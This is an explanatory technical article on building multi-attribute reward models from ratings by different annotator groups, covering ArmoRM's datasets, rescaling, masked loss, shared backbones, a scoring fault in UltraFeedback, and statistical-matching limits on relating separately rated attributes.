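# Building one reward model from attributes rated by different groups of annotators

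## Reward models with several attributes and who rates them

A reward model predicts how raters would judge an AI system's response. Developers use its scores to train the system to make high-scoring responses more likely. Many reward models give each response a single score, while others give a separate score for each attribute, such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity. The ratings for different attributes can come from different people, or from sources other than people.

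Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained a reward model called ArmoRM to predict several attributes, including "helpfulness" as rated by some 200 paid annotators in the United States and "honesty" as rated by OpenAI's language model GPT-4. ArmoRM multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the products. The arithmetic works because the researchers first put all the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, but it isn't obvious what the total measures.

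### What the scores are for

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train with a reward model, developers collect judgements of responses, fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the AI system so that its responses earn higher rewards. They use a reward model because the last step needs far more judgements than anyone wants to pay for. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained a fairly small chat model this way over 80 rounds, with 512 new responses in each, which made about 41,000 responses to score.

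A reward model can also help with no further training at all: the chat model writes several responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Against an older OpenAI model, Cui and colleagues saw their chat model's win rate go from 76.5% with one response to 91.5% with the best of sixteen. (GPT-4 judged those contests, and GPT-4 had also supplied much of the reward model's training data, which is a reason to discount the figure somewhat.)

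The people or models that supply the ratings have a lot of influence over the finished system. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, trained the same Llama model against different reward models, one built from judgements of English responses and another from judgements of responses in other languages. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user prompts, the Llama model scored 62.4 before this training, 87.0 after training with the English reward model and 69.8 with the multilingual one. The training prompts differed too, so the ratings can't account for the whole gap. A reward model's flaws also carry over. If it gives extra credit for length, the system trained on it drifts towards long responses, whether or not they are better.

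### Choices and ratings

There are two common ways to train a reward model, and they need different data.

One uses choices. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952, treats each item as having a hidden strength $p$, so that item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual next step, which is to write each strength as $e^{r}$. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, this yields

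$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$L_{BT} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If the two rewards are equal, the predicted chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response's reward is higher by 1, the chance rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31; if it is lower by 1, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this loss across many thousands of pairs. This is still the standard method, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes it in the same terms, with labels from human annotators, a prompted language model, or both.

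The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. One can therefore add the same number to both rewards without changing the loss, even if that number differs from prompt to prompt. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *HelpSteer2* that, as a result, a response with reward 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response with reward 2 on another.

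The other way uses ratings. An annotator gives a response a number on a fixed scale, and the model learns to predict the number. The usual loss is the squared error,

$$L_{reg} = \big(\hat r(x,y) - r\big)^2,$$

where $r$ is the annotator's rating and $\hat r$ the prediction. A prediction of 3.2 for a response rated 4 costs 0.64. Here the output takes its zero point and its units from the rating scale, so a 4 is supposed to beat a 2 on any prompt. (That holds only as far as annotators apply the scale evenly from prompt to prompt.)

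For a while, nobody could compare the two methods fairly because public datasets had only one kind of label or the other. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both kinds for the same prompts and responses in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the reward model should score the better of two responses higher. Regression on helpfulness ratings got 93.0% and the plain Bradley-Terry loss got 91.5%. A Bradley-Terry variant that gives strong preferences more weight got 92.7%, or 93.7% when it started from the regression model. These differences are small, and much the same team dropped the benchmark a year later as nearly saturated and full of artefacts, so the results are too little evidence to say which method is better.

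When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so a five-point scale is evidently coarser than their judgement. Converting ratings into choices also loses something. Wang and colleagues tried this in early experiments by comparing the numbers, and found the resulting choices lacklustre for Bradley-Terry training.

### Heads and the reward vector

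Whichever loss the developer picks, the machinery is much the same. The developer takes a language model, removes the final layer that produces the next word, and puts a small linear layer in its place. For a prompt and response, the language model computes a long list of numbers, $f(x,y)$, at the end of the text. A head is a set of weights $w_i$ that turns this list into one score:

$$\hat r_i(x,y) = w_i^{\top} f(x,y).$$

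This is an ordinary reward model when it has one head. If it has $k$ heads that all take the same list as input, it outputs a reward vector $(\hat r_1, \dots, \hat r_k)$ with one entry per attribute, and the regression loss is the sum of the squared errors over the heads.

A choice between two responses records which one won but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists this among the basic failings of single-score models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the problem "scalar collapse" and suggests separate heads as one remedy. ArmoRM's developers give a hypothetical case in which a high score turns out to be 40% helpfulness and 60% length. Scoring the attributes separately lets someone see that split and act on it.

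Separate heads don't necessarily make a reward model more accurate. On RewardBench, the regression model with five attributes scored 92.4%, slightly below the one trained on helpfulness alone. The extra heads did make the model easier to interpret, because they gave a separate score for each attribute.

### Who does the rating

A head learns to imitate ratings, so it can only be as clear as they are. The ratings come from a *source*, which is one dataset together with the raters, rubric (the written scoring instructions) and rating scale that produced it. The raters, or annotator population, may be crowdworkers, experts or a language model. NVIDIA's HelpSteer series uses human raters. It began with *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) and continued with HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3-Preference. UltraFeedback is the best-known source that uses a language model as the rater.

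| Dataset | Raters | What they judged | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | About 200 US annotators | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | 0 to 4 for each |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 US annotators | The same five attributes | 0 to 4 for each |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, with specialist groups | Which of two responses is better, and by how much | −3 to 3 |
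| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | 1 to 5 for each |

The HelpSteer annotators were contractors whom NVIDIA hired through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They had to pass an English assessment, take a training course and rate 35 sample responses as a test. They then rated each response on its own. Wang and colleagues preferred this to pairwise comparison partly because it takes less work, since ten responses to a prompt need ten ratings but 45 comparisons.

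HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 were both annotated through Scale AI and use the same attributes and scale, but their rating procedures differed. HelpSteer had one annotator per response. HelpSteer2 had at least three, and two more were added when the first three disagreed strongly about helpfulness. HelpSteer2 annotators also rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which Wang and colleagues found gave better-calibrated scores.

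NVIDIA sought expert annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference. Scale AI recruited annotators for general, science and coding prompts, and Translated recruited those for multilingual prompts. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, coding annotators needed work experience in software engineering, and multilingual annotators needed fluency in the language. General annotators had no comparable requirement. The published labels compare two responses, on a scale from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better", so a developer can't simply train an expert-rated "correctness" head on them by regression.

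For UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues collected 255,864 responses to 63,967 instructions from a pool of 17 models. They asked GPT-4 to score four responses at a time on one attribute, following a written description of each score and giving a reason. GPT-4 also gave each response an overall score from 1 to 10, in a separate request that showed it only that response. The "honesty" attribute covers only whether the response shows awareness of what the model knows and doesn't know, and expresses uncertainty accordingly, while factual accuracy comes under "truthfulness".

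### Why developers mix sources

Cost is the most obvious reason to use a language model as the rater. UltraFeedback, rated by GPT-4, has about twelve times as many rated responses as HelpSteer2, which used human annotators and discarded roughly half of the annotations it collected. A developer who wants ratings for a few more attributes on a few hundred thousand responses will be strongly tempted to get them from a language model.

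No single source covers everything that a general assistant has to do. HelpSteer2 removed coding prompts because its annotators lacked the expertise, and non-English prompts because they could be relied on only for English. UltraFeedback did not set out to include safety conversations, and ArmoRM took its safety ratings from a separate dataset.

Expertise matters more for some prompts than others. When GPT-4 and student annotators disagreed on reasoning tasks in the UltraFeedback study, Cui and colleagues had an expert work out the correct answers, which were close to the students' judgments. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, so the finding is dated. Still, Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that leading AI companies were hiring human specialists to label data despite having the strongest models, and took this as a sign that specialist ratings were worth paying for.

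Licensing is mostly a reason to use human raters rather than GPT-4. OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer team cited this in explaining why it stayed with human raters. The team's datasets are licensed for commercial use. A university group can freely combine GPT-4's ratings with NVIDIA's, but a company may have to leave GPT-4's out.

### What "coherent" can mean

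Suppose a developer merges several of these sources into a reward vector with a dozen entries. Someone who asks whether the vector is coherent may mean any of three questions, which can have different answers.

ArmoRM's helpfulness head is fairly well defined, because it predicts the score that HelpSteer's annotators would have given a response under HelpSteer's rubric, from 0 to 4 before rescaling. The name "helpfulness" alone would not be enough to define it. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reuses the instructions that UltraFeedback gave models to produce different kinds of response, but the text that UltraFeedback lists under "honesty" appears there under "truthfulness", and vice versa. These instructions are for writing responses, not rating them, but they show how easily a label can end up with the wrong definition.

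They may instead be asking whether anyone knows how the heads relate, for example whether responses that score high on honesty also tend to score high on helpfulness. Within HelpSteer, this kind of question is easy to settle because every response has all five ratings. Some of the overlap is by design, since under the HelpSteer3 guidelines annotators should take all the other attributes into account when rating helpfulness. Across sources, the question is much harder. In ArmoRM's training data, a response from HelpSteer has HelpSteer's five ratings but no honesty rating from GPT-4, so the data contain no direct evidence of how GPT-4's honesty ratings relate to HelpSteer's ratings.

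The third question is whether a gain on one attribute can make up for a loss on another, and a yes to the other two questions doesn't settle it. Temperature and air pressure are both well defined, and meteorologists understand how they are related, but nobody adds them up. Suppose annotators rate helpfulness from 0 to 4 and GPT-4 rates honesty from 1 to 5. Response A gets 3 for helpfulness and 3 for honesty, while response B gets 2 and 4. When both scales are converted to run from 0 to 1, A has 0.75 and 0.50, B has 0.50 and 0.75, and with equal weights they tie. The tie is meaningful only if the annotators' step from 2 to 3 in helpfulness is worth exactly as much as GPT-4's step from 3 to 4 in honesty, and neither the annotators nor GPT-4 weighed one against the other.

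## How ratings from different sources are merged into one model

The simplest way to merge sources is to convert all ratings into choices between two responses. Cui and colleagues did roughly this for UltraRM, the reward model they built on UltraFeedback. They averaged GPT-4's four attribute scores into one score per response, added three other public preference datasets, and trained a model with a single output. Because choices have no scale, datasets rated from 1 to 5 can be combined with datasets rated from 0 to 4. But the conversion discards the separate attributes and the size of the gap between two responses. As Wang and colleagues point out in the ArmoRM paper, a pair with scores of 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair with scores of 2 and 3.

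In 2023, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA combined their HelpSteer dataset with Open Assistant, a dataset of responses rated by volunteers. They rescaled Open Assistant's labels to match HelpSteer's range of 0 to 4, then trained a Llama 2 model with nine heads, five for HelpSteer's attributes and four for Open Assistant's quality, creativity, humour and toxicity. They thought Open Assistant's "quality" was the closest match to their "helpfulness", but still gave each its own head.

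ArmoRM did the same with eight datasets a year later. It is the clearest documented case because its developers listed each mismatch between the datasets and how they handled it.

### ArmoRM's datasets

| Dataset | Examples | Heads | Raters | Original scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | About 200 US annotators | 0 to 4 |
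| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | GPT-4 | 1 to 10 for the overall score, 1 to 5 for the rest |
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | Safety | People | True or false |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Complexity, style, explanation, instruction-following, readability | A language model | — |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | Score | — | — |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality | — | — |
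| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | "Judge-LM" rating | — | — |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | None of its own | — | — |

A dash marks a detail that the ArmoRM paper leaves out. Wang and colleagues name the raters only for HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. The titles of the BeaverTails and CodeUltraFeedback papers indicate the kind of rater, calling the first a "human-preference dataset" and the second an "LLM-as-a-judge dataset". For the remaining four, a reader has to go back to the original dataset to find out whose ratings a head predicts. This is a gap in the documentation of a model promoted as having scores that people can interpret.

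The listed datasets contain about 585,000 examples in total. UltraFeedback and Prometheus make up three quarters of these, and HelpSteer only 6%. The ratings are sparse. A table with a row for each example and a column for each of the 19 attributes would have about 11.1 million cells. Assuming every example has all of its own dataset's ratings, about 1.9 million cells (17%) would be filled.

### Rescaling to between 0 and 1

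The first mismatch was the scales. Wang and colleagues applied a linear transformation to each dataset so that all ratings fell between 0 and 1. The textbook version, for a scale that runs from $a$ to $b$, is

$$r' = \frac{r-a}{b-a},$$

which turns a HelpSteer rating of 3 into 0.75. BeaverTails has only two ratings, so True (safe) became 1 and False (unsafe) became 0.

The paper gives UltraFeedback's scale as 1 to 10, which is right for the overall score but not for the other four attributes. If the formula were applied to those four with $b=10$, GPT-4's top score of 5 would become 0.44. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues describe UltraFeedback's attributes as having five distinct ratings each, so the 1 to 10 is probably an error in the write-up and not in the data.

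HelpSteer's ratings don't seem to have followed the textbook formula either. In the model card that comes with the ArmoRM download, Wang, Xiong and colleagues give code for converting the HelpSteer heads' outputs back to the original scale. The code multiplies by 5 and subtracts 0.5. Run backwards, that is

$$r' = \frac{r+0.5}{5},$$

so the five possible ratings become 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The worst HelpSteer rating would then sit at 0.1, while the worst BeaverTails rating sits at 0.

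The choice of conversion doesn't change how any one head ranks responses, because a linear regression with a constant term produces the same order whichever version of the ratings it trains on. It matters when someone adds heads together, because the width of each scale then acts as a hidden weight. One step up in HelpSteer's helpfulness adds 0.2 under the model card's conversion and 0.25 under the textbook formula, while the single step from unsafe to safe adds 1.

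### Similar attributes get separate heads

HelpSteer and UltraFeedback both have an attribute called helpfulness, and HelpSteer's correctness is close to UltraFeedback's truthfulness. Wang and colleagues chose to keep overlapping attributes separate because different judges had rated them under different rubrics.

Suppose that, for a certain kind of response, helpfulness ratings average 0.75 from HelpSteer's annotators and 0.50 from GPT-4 in UltraFeedback, and that such responses are equally common in both datasets. A single helpfulness head trained on both datasets with squared error would predict near the average of all the ratings. With 35,000 examples from HelpSteer and 240,000 from UltraFeedback, that average is 0.53, which is close to GPT-4's average but doesn't represent either source's view. Separate heads would predict 0.75 and 0.50, so a reader could see that the two sources disagree.

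Under this policy, HelpSteer's helpfulness head learns from only 35,000 ratings, even though 275,000 ratings of something called helpfulness were available. The vector also contains repetition, with two heads for helpfulness, two for complexity, two for instruction-following, and four (UltraFeedback's overall score, Prometheus's score and the two from Argilla's datasets) whose names suggest they rate the response as a whole. A plain average over the 19 heads would therefore count general quality several times and safety once.

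Argilla-Math-Preference is an exception. Its ratings train the same head as UltraFeedback's instruction-following ratings, and the paper doesn't explain why. Sharing a head is reasonable if both datasets used the same rater, rubric and scale, as Wang and colleagues' argument for separate heads would require. The mathematics ratings make up only 1% of that head's training data, so if they followed a different standard, it would have little effect, mostly on mathematics prompts.

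### Leaving out the missing ratings

Separate heads create a new problem, which is that no example has a rating for all of them. A HelpSteer response has five ratings and fourteen blanks. Wang and colleagues ignored the blanks and computed the loss on whatever ratings an example had. This is a *masked loss*. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the example has a rating for attribute $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The loss for one example is then

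$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{19} m_i\,\big(\hat r_i(x,y) - r_i\big)^2.$$

The ArmoRM model card has a real case to try this on. The prompt asks for synonyms for the word "beautiful", and the response is a bare list of nine words. (It includes "stunning" twice, and "nicely" and "beautifully", which aren't adjectives. The annotators gave it 3 out of 4 for correctness anyway.) The example comes from HelpSteer's validation set, so ArmoRM didn't train on it, but the sums would be the same for a training example. Using the conversion from the model card:

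| Attribute | Annotators' rating | Rescaled | ArmoRM's prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3 | 0.70 | 0.656 | 0.002 |
| Correctness | 3 | 0.70 | 0.672 | 0.001 |
| Coherence | 4 | 0.90 | 0.797 | 0.011 |
| Complexity | 2 | 0.50 | 0.377 | 0.015 |
| Verbosity | 2 | 0.50 | 0.359 | 0.020 |
| The other 14 | None | None | Ignored | 0 |

The loss is the sum of the last column, about 0.048. To see which heads would change, one can take the slope of the loss with respect to a head's weights:

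$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = 2\,m_i\,\big(\hat r_i(x,y) - r_i\big)\,f(x,y).$$

The prediction for verbosity is 0.141 too low, so training on this example would raise it. For honesty, safety and twelve other heads, $m_i$ and the slope are both 0, so the example updates only five of the nineteen heads.

Filling the blanks with zeros and skipping the mask would train the safety head to predict "unsafe" for nearly every response. A zero in the safety column means "unsafe", and only about 5% of the corpus has a real safety rating. The list of synonyms would therefore count as unsafe, as would every other response from outside BeaverTails.

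Masking keeps false ratings out of training but doesn't fill in the missing ones. The safety head is trained only on BeaverTails, whose creators deliberately selected offensive material, and the five code heads are trained only on responses about code. After training, however, all 19 heads score every response. In the model card's demonstration, the code-complexity head has the largest weight in the final score for the synonyms question. That head's score is an extrapolation, because nobody had rated a list of synonyms for code complexity.

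### What the heads share

Wang and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the heads, a method known as linear probing. A developer could also train both together, which is how the loss in the ArmoRM paper is written. With the model frozen, they ran each prompt and response through it once, saved the list of numbers $f(x,y)$ that came out at the end, and fitted the heads to those lists with an off-the-shelf linear regression routine. The regression can run on an ordinary CPU.

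When $f$ is fixed, the masked loss splits into separate problems, one for each head. If $D_i$ is the set of examples that have a rating for attribute $i$, the routine chooses

$$w_i = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{n \in D_i} \big(w^{\top} f(x_n,y_n) - r_{n,i}\big)^2.$$

The sum for GPT-4's honesty ratings contains no HelpSteer examples, so deleting HelpSteer from the corpus would not change the honesty head. Likewise, UltraFeedback's size gives it no influence over HelpSteer's heads. If Wang and colleagues had also trained the language model, all the sources would have influenced the same $f$, and UltraFeedback, with about 64% of all the ratings, would probably have influenced it most.

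So ArmoRM is less merged than it looks. It amounts to 19 regressions that happen to use the same inputs.

The heads take their input, $f$, from a frozen model called FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. A team that included four of ArmoRM's five developers had already trained it as a Bradley-Terry reward model. Choices between whole responses therefore shaped $f$ before any attribute ratings were used, and $f$ presumably best represents whatever helps predict those choices. Every head computes its score from $f$ alone, so if two responses have the same $f$, all 19 heads score them identically, however differently the raters judged them. If $f$ doesn't encode a distinction that affected GPT-4's honesty ratings, the honesty head can't learn that distinction from any number of ratings.

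This could make the heads' scores resemble one another more than the raters' scores did, though the raters may also have had similar leanings to begin with. The scores from most of ArmoRM's heads were correlated with verbosity, and Wang and colleagues later added a correction for that.

### A fault in one source

Independent heads have a practical advantage when something is wrong with one of the datasets, and something was wrong with UltraFeedback.

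Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, found the fault while preparing training data for a chat model, Notus. Its staff sorted the preferred responses by overall score, read the highest-scoring ones, and saw that some were plainly bad. They then checked the critiques GPT-4 had written along with the scores, which were highly negative even though the recorded score was 10, the maximum. They soon found hundreds of such cases, reported the bug, and eventually narrowed it down to about 2,000 examples.

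The critiques matched the quality of the responses, so GPT-4's judgement was apparently fine, but the scores were wrong. Checking how well GPT-4 applies a rubric would not have caught this, nor would checking that all scores lie between 1 and 10.

Two thousand responses are under 1% of UltraFeedback's roughly 256,000, but the damage depends on how a developer uses the scores. If the response with the highest overall score becomes the preferred one, a terrible response with a 10 beats or ties every other response to the same prompt. The model then trains on the reverse of what the rater meant. Argilla avoided this problem by using the ratings for separate attributes instead of the overall score.

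ArmoRM has 19 attributes, one of which is the overall score. In a model built like it, the false 10s would distort the overall-score head but not the other 18. Wang and colleagues don't record which copy of UltraFeedback they used, or whether it still had the fault, so it is unknown whether ArmoRM itself was affected.

### Later models on the same ratings

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) reuses ArmoRM's eight datasets and 19 attributes with a frozen backbone, but predicts a range of ratings for each attribute instead of one number. Dorka fitted 19 regressions per attribute, one for every fifth percentile from the 5th to the 95th. The loss for the 90th percentile penalizes a prediction that is too low nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the prediction up until about 90% of ratings fall below it. To save computation,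 Dorka used at most 60,000 ratings per attribute. Going by the listed sizes, that limit reduces the data only for UltraFeedback's five attributes and Prometheus's one. Each attribute is fitted independently, so this doesn't change the predictions for the other 13.

*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains a head for choices and several heads for attribute ratings together on one shared embedding. In ArmoRM, the backbone learned from choices first, and the heads learned from ratings afterwards. One reason for training them together is that good multi-attribute ratings are scarce, so reward models that depend on them alone are often weak. That scarcity may also explain why a corpus from 2024 is still used.

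In September 2026, Wang, He and colleagues trained on the ArmoRM data again in *Diffusion Reward Models*. They count 569,000 examples, slightly fewer than the total of the dataset sizes in the ArmoRM paper. Like ArmoRM, their model uses a frozen FsfairX backbone, but they replaced the 19 linear heads with a single small network of about 12 million parameters. They did this because people often disagree about the same response, so they think a model should output a spread of possible reward vectors.

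The network is a diffusion model, the kind of system best known for generating images. Training begins with an example's 19 ratings, $r_0$, with zeros standing in for the missing ones. The training program mixes these with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$r_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,r_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

Here $t$ is a step between 1 and 1,000, and $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so that late steps are almost pure noise. The network receives the noisy vector, the step, the backbone's $f(x,y)$ and the mask $m$, and it predicts the noise, $\hat\epsilon$. The loss counts only the attributes that have ratings:

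$$L = \frac{1}{\sum_i m_i}\sum_{i=1}^{19} m_i\,(\hat\epsilon_i - \epsilon_i)^2.$$

To score a new response, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in ten steps, which leaves a reward vector. It does this from 32 random starting points, and the resulting vectors form the spread.

This is ArmoRM's masked loss with noise in place of ratings, divided by the number of ratings the example has. The one safety rating on a BeaverTails example therefore counts as much as the five ratings on a HelpSteer example combined. This weighting matters because a single network produces all 19 scores, so the balance between sources affects every score, and an error in one source can spread to attributes that another source supplied. It would hardly matter in ArmoRM, where each head has its own regression.

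The network takes the mask as an input because it could not otherwise tell a rating of zero from a missing one. But the mask also reveals which dataset an example came from, since any example with a safety rating comes from BeaverTails and any example with HelpSteer's five ratings comes from HelpSteer. When Wang and colleagues score new responses, they set all 19 entries of the mask to 1, a pattern that no training example had. They compared this with generating the attributes in groups, using the masks from training. On RewardBench v2, a successor to RewardBench, the model scored 65.6 with the full mask and 65.1 with the training masks. They conclude that producing all the scores together does no harm and can make better use of the relations between attributes. The claim of no harm seems fair, but the claimed benefit is doubtful because the difference of 0.5 is about the same as the standard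 deviation of the model's score between random seeds.

The network also could have learned only some of the relations between attributes. HelpSteer has correctness and verbosity ratings for the same response, so the network can learn how the two vary together. But no example has ratings from both HelpSteer and GPT-4, so any correlation between a HelpSteer score and a GPT-4 score across the 32 vectors isn't based on ratings of the same response.

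## What separate ratings reveal about how attributes relate

ArmoRM's training data can't show whether the responses that HelpSteer's annotators find helpful are also the ones that GPT-4 finds honest, because no response has both ratings. Statisticians have dealt with this problem in surveys for decades, calling it *statistical matching* or *data fusion*. Fosdick, De Yoreo and Reiter (2015) describe a typical case in *Categorical Data Fusion Using Auxiliary Information*. The publisher HarperCollins wanted to know where to advertise to a given author's readers, but its data on which authors people read and where people discover new books came from two surveys of different people.

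In general, one file has X and Y, another has X and Z, and no record has both Y and Z. X is whatever the files share, such as the respondents' age and gender. The files show how Y and Z each vary with X, but not how Y and Z are related among people with the same X. Many joint distributions fit both files equally well, so statisticians say that the joint distribution is not *identified*. To get a single answer, an analyst has to add an assumption, usually *conditional independence*, which means that among records with the same X, knowing Y gives no further information about Z.

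### How many responses are both helpful and safe

Suppose crowdworkers rate a random sample from a large pool of responses and find 60% helpful. Experts rate another random sample from the same pool and find 70% safe. A developer wants to know how many responses in the pool are both helpful and safe.

The answer is at most 60%, since a response that is both has to be helpful. It is at least 30%, because 40% of responses are unhelpful and 30% are unsafe, so even if no response fails on both counts, the failures take up only 70% of the pool. For any two shares $p$ and $q$, the same reasoning gives the *Fréchet bounds*:

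$$\max(0,\;p+q-1)\;\le\;P(\text{both})\;\le\;\min(p,q).$$

If one group of annotators rates 60% of responses helpful and another rates 70% of the same responses safe, the share that are both helpful and safe could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. If the developer assumes that helpfulness and safety are independent, the share is 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%, but the ratings fit 35% or 55% equally well.

Now suppose that half of the prompts are benign and half are risky, and that the developer knows which is which in both samples.

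| Prompts | Helpful | Safe | Both, at least | Both, at most | Both, if independent within the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 90% | 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Risky | 30% | 40% | 0% | 30% | 12% |
| All | 60% | 70% | 45% | 60% | 51% |

Every response to a benign prompt is safe, so the 90% that are helpful are both helpful and safe. The only uncertainty is in the risky prompts, which narrows the overall range to between 45% and 60%. Assuming independence within each prompt type gives 51%. The earlier figure of 42% falls outside the new range, so it was wrong, but this error could not be detected from the pooled ratings alone.

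More ratings of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Zhang (2015), in *On Proxy Variables and Categorical Data Fusion*, separates sampling uncertainty, which shrinks as samples grow, from identification uncertainty, which can stay the same even with infinitely many observations. For two yes-or-no attributes, the width of the range is the smallest of $p$, $1-p$, $q$ and $1-q$. For the whole pool, that is 30 points. After the split, it is 0 for benign prompts and 30 for risky ones, which average to 15. Splitting by X never widens the range, but it helps only if X is informative.

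Zhang finds that the best X is often a *proxy*, a rougher measurement of the target itself. In a labour survey, for example, being registered as a job-seeker is a proxy for being unemployed. Similarly, a developer could try having one cheap language model label every response in both files as safe or unsafe, then computing the range separately for each label.

Under some conditions, incomplete records can narrow the range of possible relationships between attributes. *Sharp Fréchet-Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation* (Tabri, 2026) considers data in which some outcomes are missing for reasons that may depend on their values. In one example, using the incomplete records lowers the highest possible share of families in the bottom fifth of incomes for all three generations from 20% to 11.25%, although no record contains two incomes. The method requires the shares for the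 whole population from another source, which a developer who merges rating datasets rarely has.

### How well the independence assumption does

Checking the assumption requires data in which the same people answered every question. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) uses such data from a 2019 American survey. If an analyst knew only the share of people with credit-card debt and the share with a car loan, the share with both could be anywhere from 0 to 40.6%. Assuming independence among people who gave the same answer about owning investments yields an estimate of 21.2%, while the true figure was 28.0%.

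Many matching methods make the assumption without stating it. The most common kind matches each record in one file to a record in the other with a similar X, then copies over that record's Z, producing what looks like a complete dataset. Rässler (2004), in *Data Fusion*, tested this on 200 simulated datasets of 5,000 records for each of several true correlations. After matching, the correlation for one pair of variables was always about 0.58, whether the true value was 0.4 or 0.8. For another pair it was always about 0.46, whether the true value was 0.8 or 0.1.

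The standard quality checks compare the distribution of Z, and its relation to X, before and after matching. Both can look fine even when the relation between Y and Z is badly wrong, so the checks miss this error.

Koo, Lim and Sohn (2026), in *Statistical Matching via Schrödinger Bridge Beyond Conditional Independence*, point out that if Y and Z are independent given X, then Z can't improve a prediction of Y for anyone who already has X. So an analyst who merges the files to get better predictions won't get them if the merge assumes this independence.

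### Averages survive, residuals don't

A reward model is less limited than this suggests, because its X is the whole text of the prompt and response, which is far more informative than a label such as "risky". Minimizing squared error pushes a regression head's output towards the average rating that its source's raters would give a particular text, $E[Y\mid X]$. Estimating this average requires only the file with Y, and the safety head likewise needs only the file with Z. The vector of these averages is therefore well defined even if nobody ever rated one response on both attributes.

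The developer can also find out how the averages relate, by running both heads on the same thousand responses and seeing whether high helpfulness scores go with high safety scores. That covers one part of the relation between the ratings themselves. The rest is in a standard identity, which Rässler uses to explain what matching gets wrong:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}\big(E[Y\mid X],\,E[Z\mid X]\big)}_{\text{how the averages move together}}+\underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z\mid X)\big]}_{\text{how the residuals move together}}.$$

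A residual is the difference between a rating and the average rating for that text. Accurate heads can be used to calculate how two attributes' average ratings vary together across texts, but separate ratings contain no information about how their residuals vary together.

If 60% of people would call a single response helpful and 70% would call it safe, perfect heads would output 0.6 and 0.7. The share who would call it both could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, for the same reason as before, except that these are now percentages of people rather than responses.

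If one person rates both attributes, the residuals can easily be correlated, since a lenient person will push both ratings up. But if a crowdworker rates helpfulness and an expert rates safety, and neither sees the other's rating, there is no reason to expect their quirks to be correlated. It is then quite plausible to assume that the residuals are independent given the full text.

A head doesn't make perfect use of the text. Suppose a response contains a subtle error that both raters would notice but $f(x,y)$, the language model's summary of the text, doesn't capture. Both ratings will then fall below the predictions. Across many such responses, the residuals the developer sees will be correlated, even though the raters worked independently.

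The possible effect is large. If the helpfulness head's predictions have a correlation of 0.7 with the ratings, and the safety head's have a correlation of 0.6, the residuals can move the correlation between the two ratings by up to

$$\sqrt{(1-0.7^2)(1-0.6^2)}\approx 0.57$$

in either direction.

### When the missing part matters

How the attributes relate often doesn't matter for a weighted sum. The average of $0.5Y+0.5Z$ is half the average of Y plus half the average of Z, regardless of how the residuals are related. The same is true when attributes are judged one at a time. *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020) explains that if each yes-or-no label counts separately, the best prediction is "yes" wherever that label's own probability exceeds one half, whether or not the labels are independent.

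This changes when a prediction counts only if every label is right. In the earlier example of risky prompts, 30% of responses are helpful and 40% are safe. If each label is scored separately, the best guesses are "unhelpful" and "unsafe". But if no response is both helpful and safe, 30% are only helpful, 40% are only safe and 30% are neither, so the most common combination is "safe but unhelpful". If the two overlap as much as possible, 60% are neither, so the most common combination is "unhelpful and unsafe". The best guess about the combination therefore depends on how many responses are both helpful and safe, which separate ratings don't measure.

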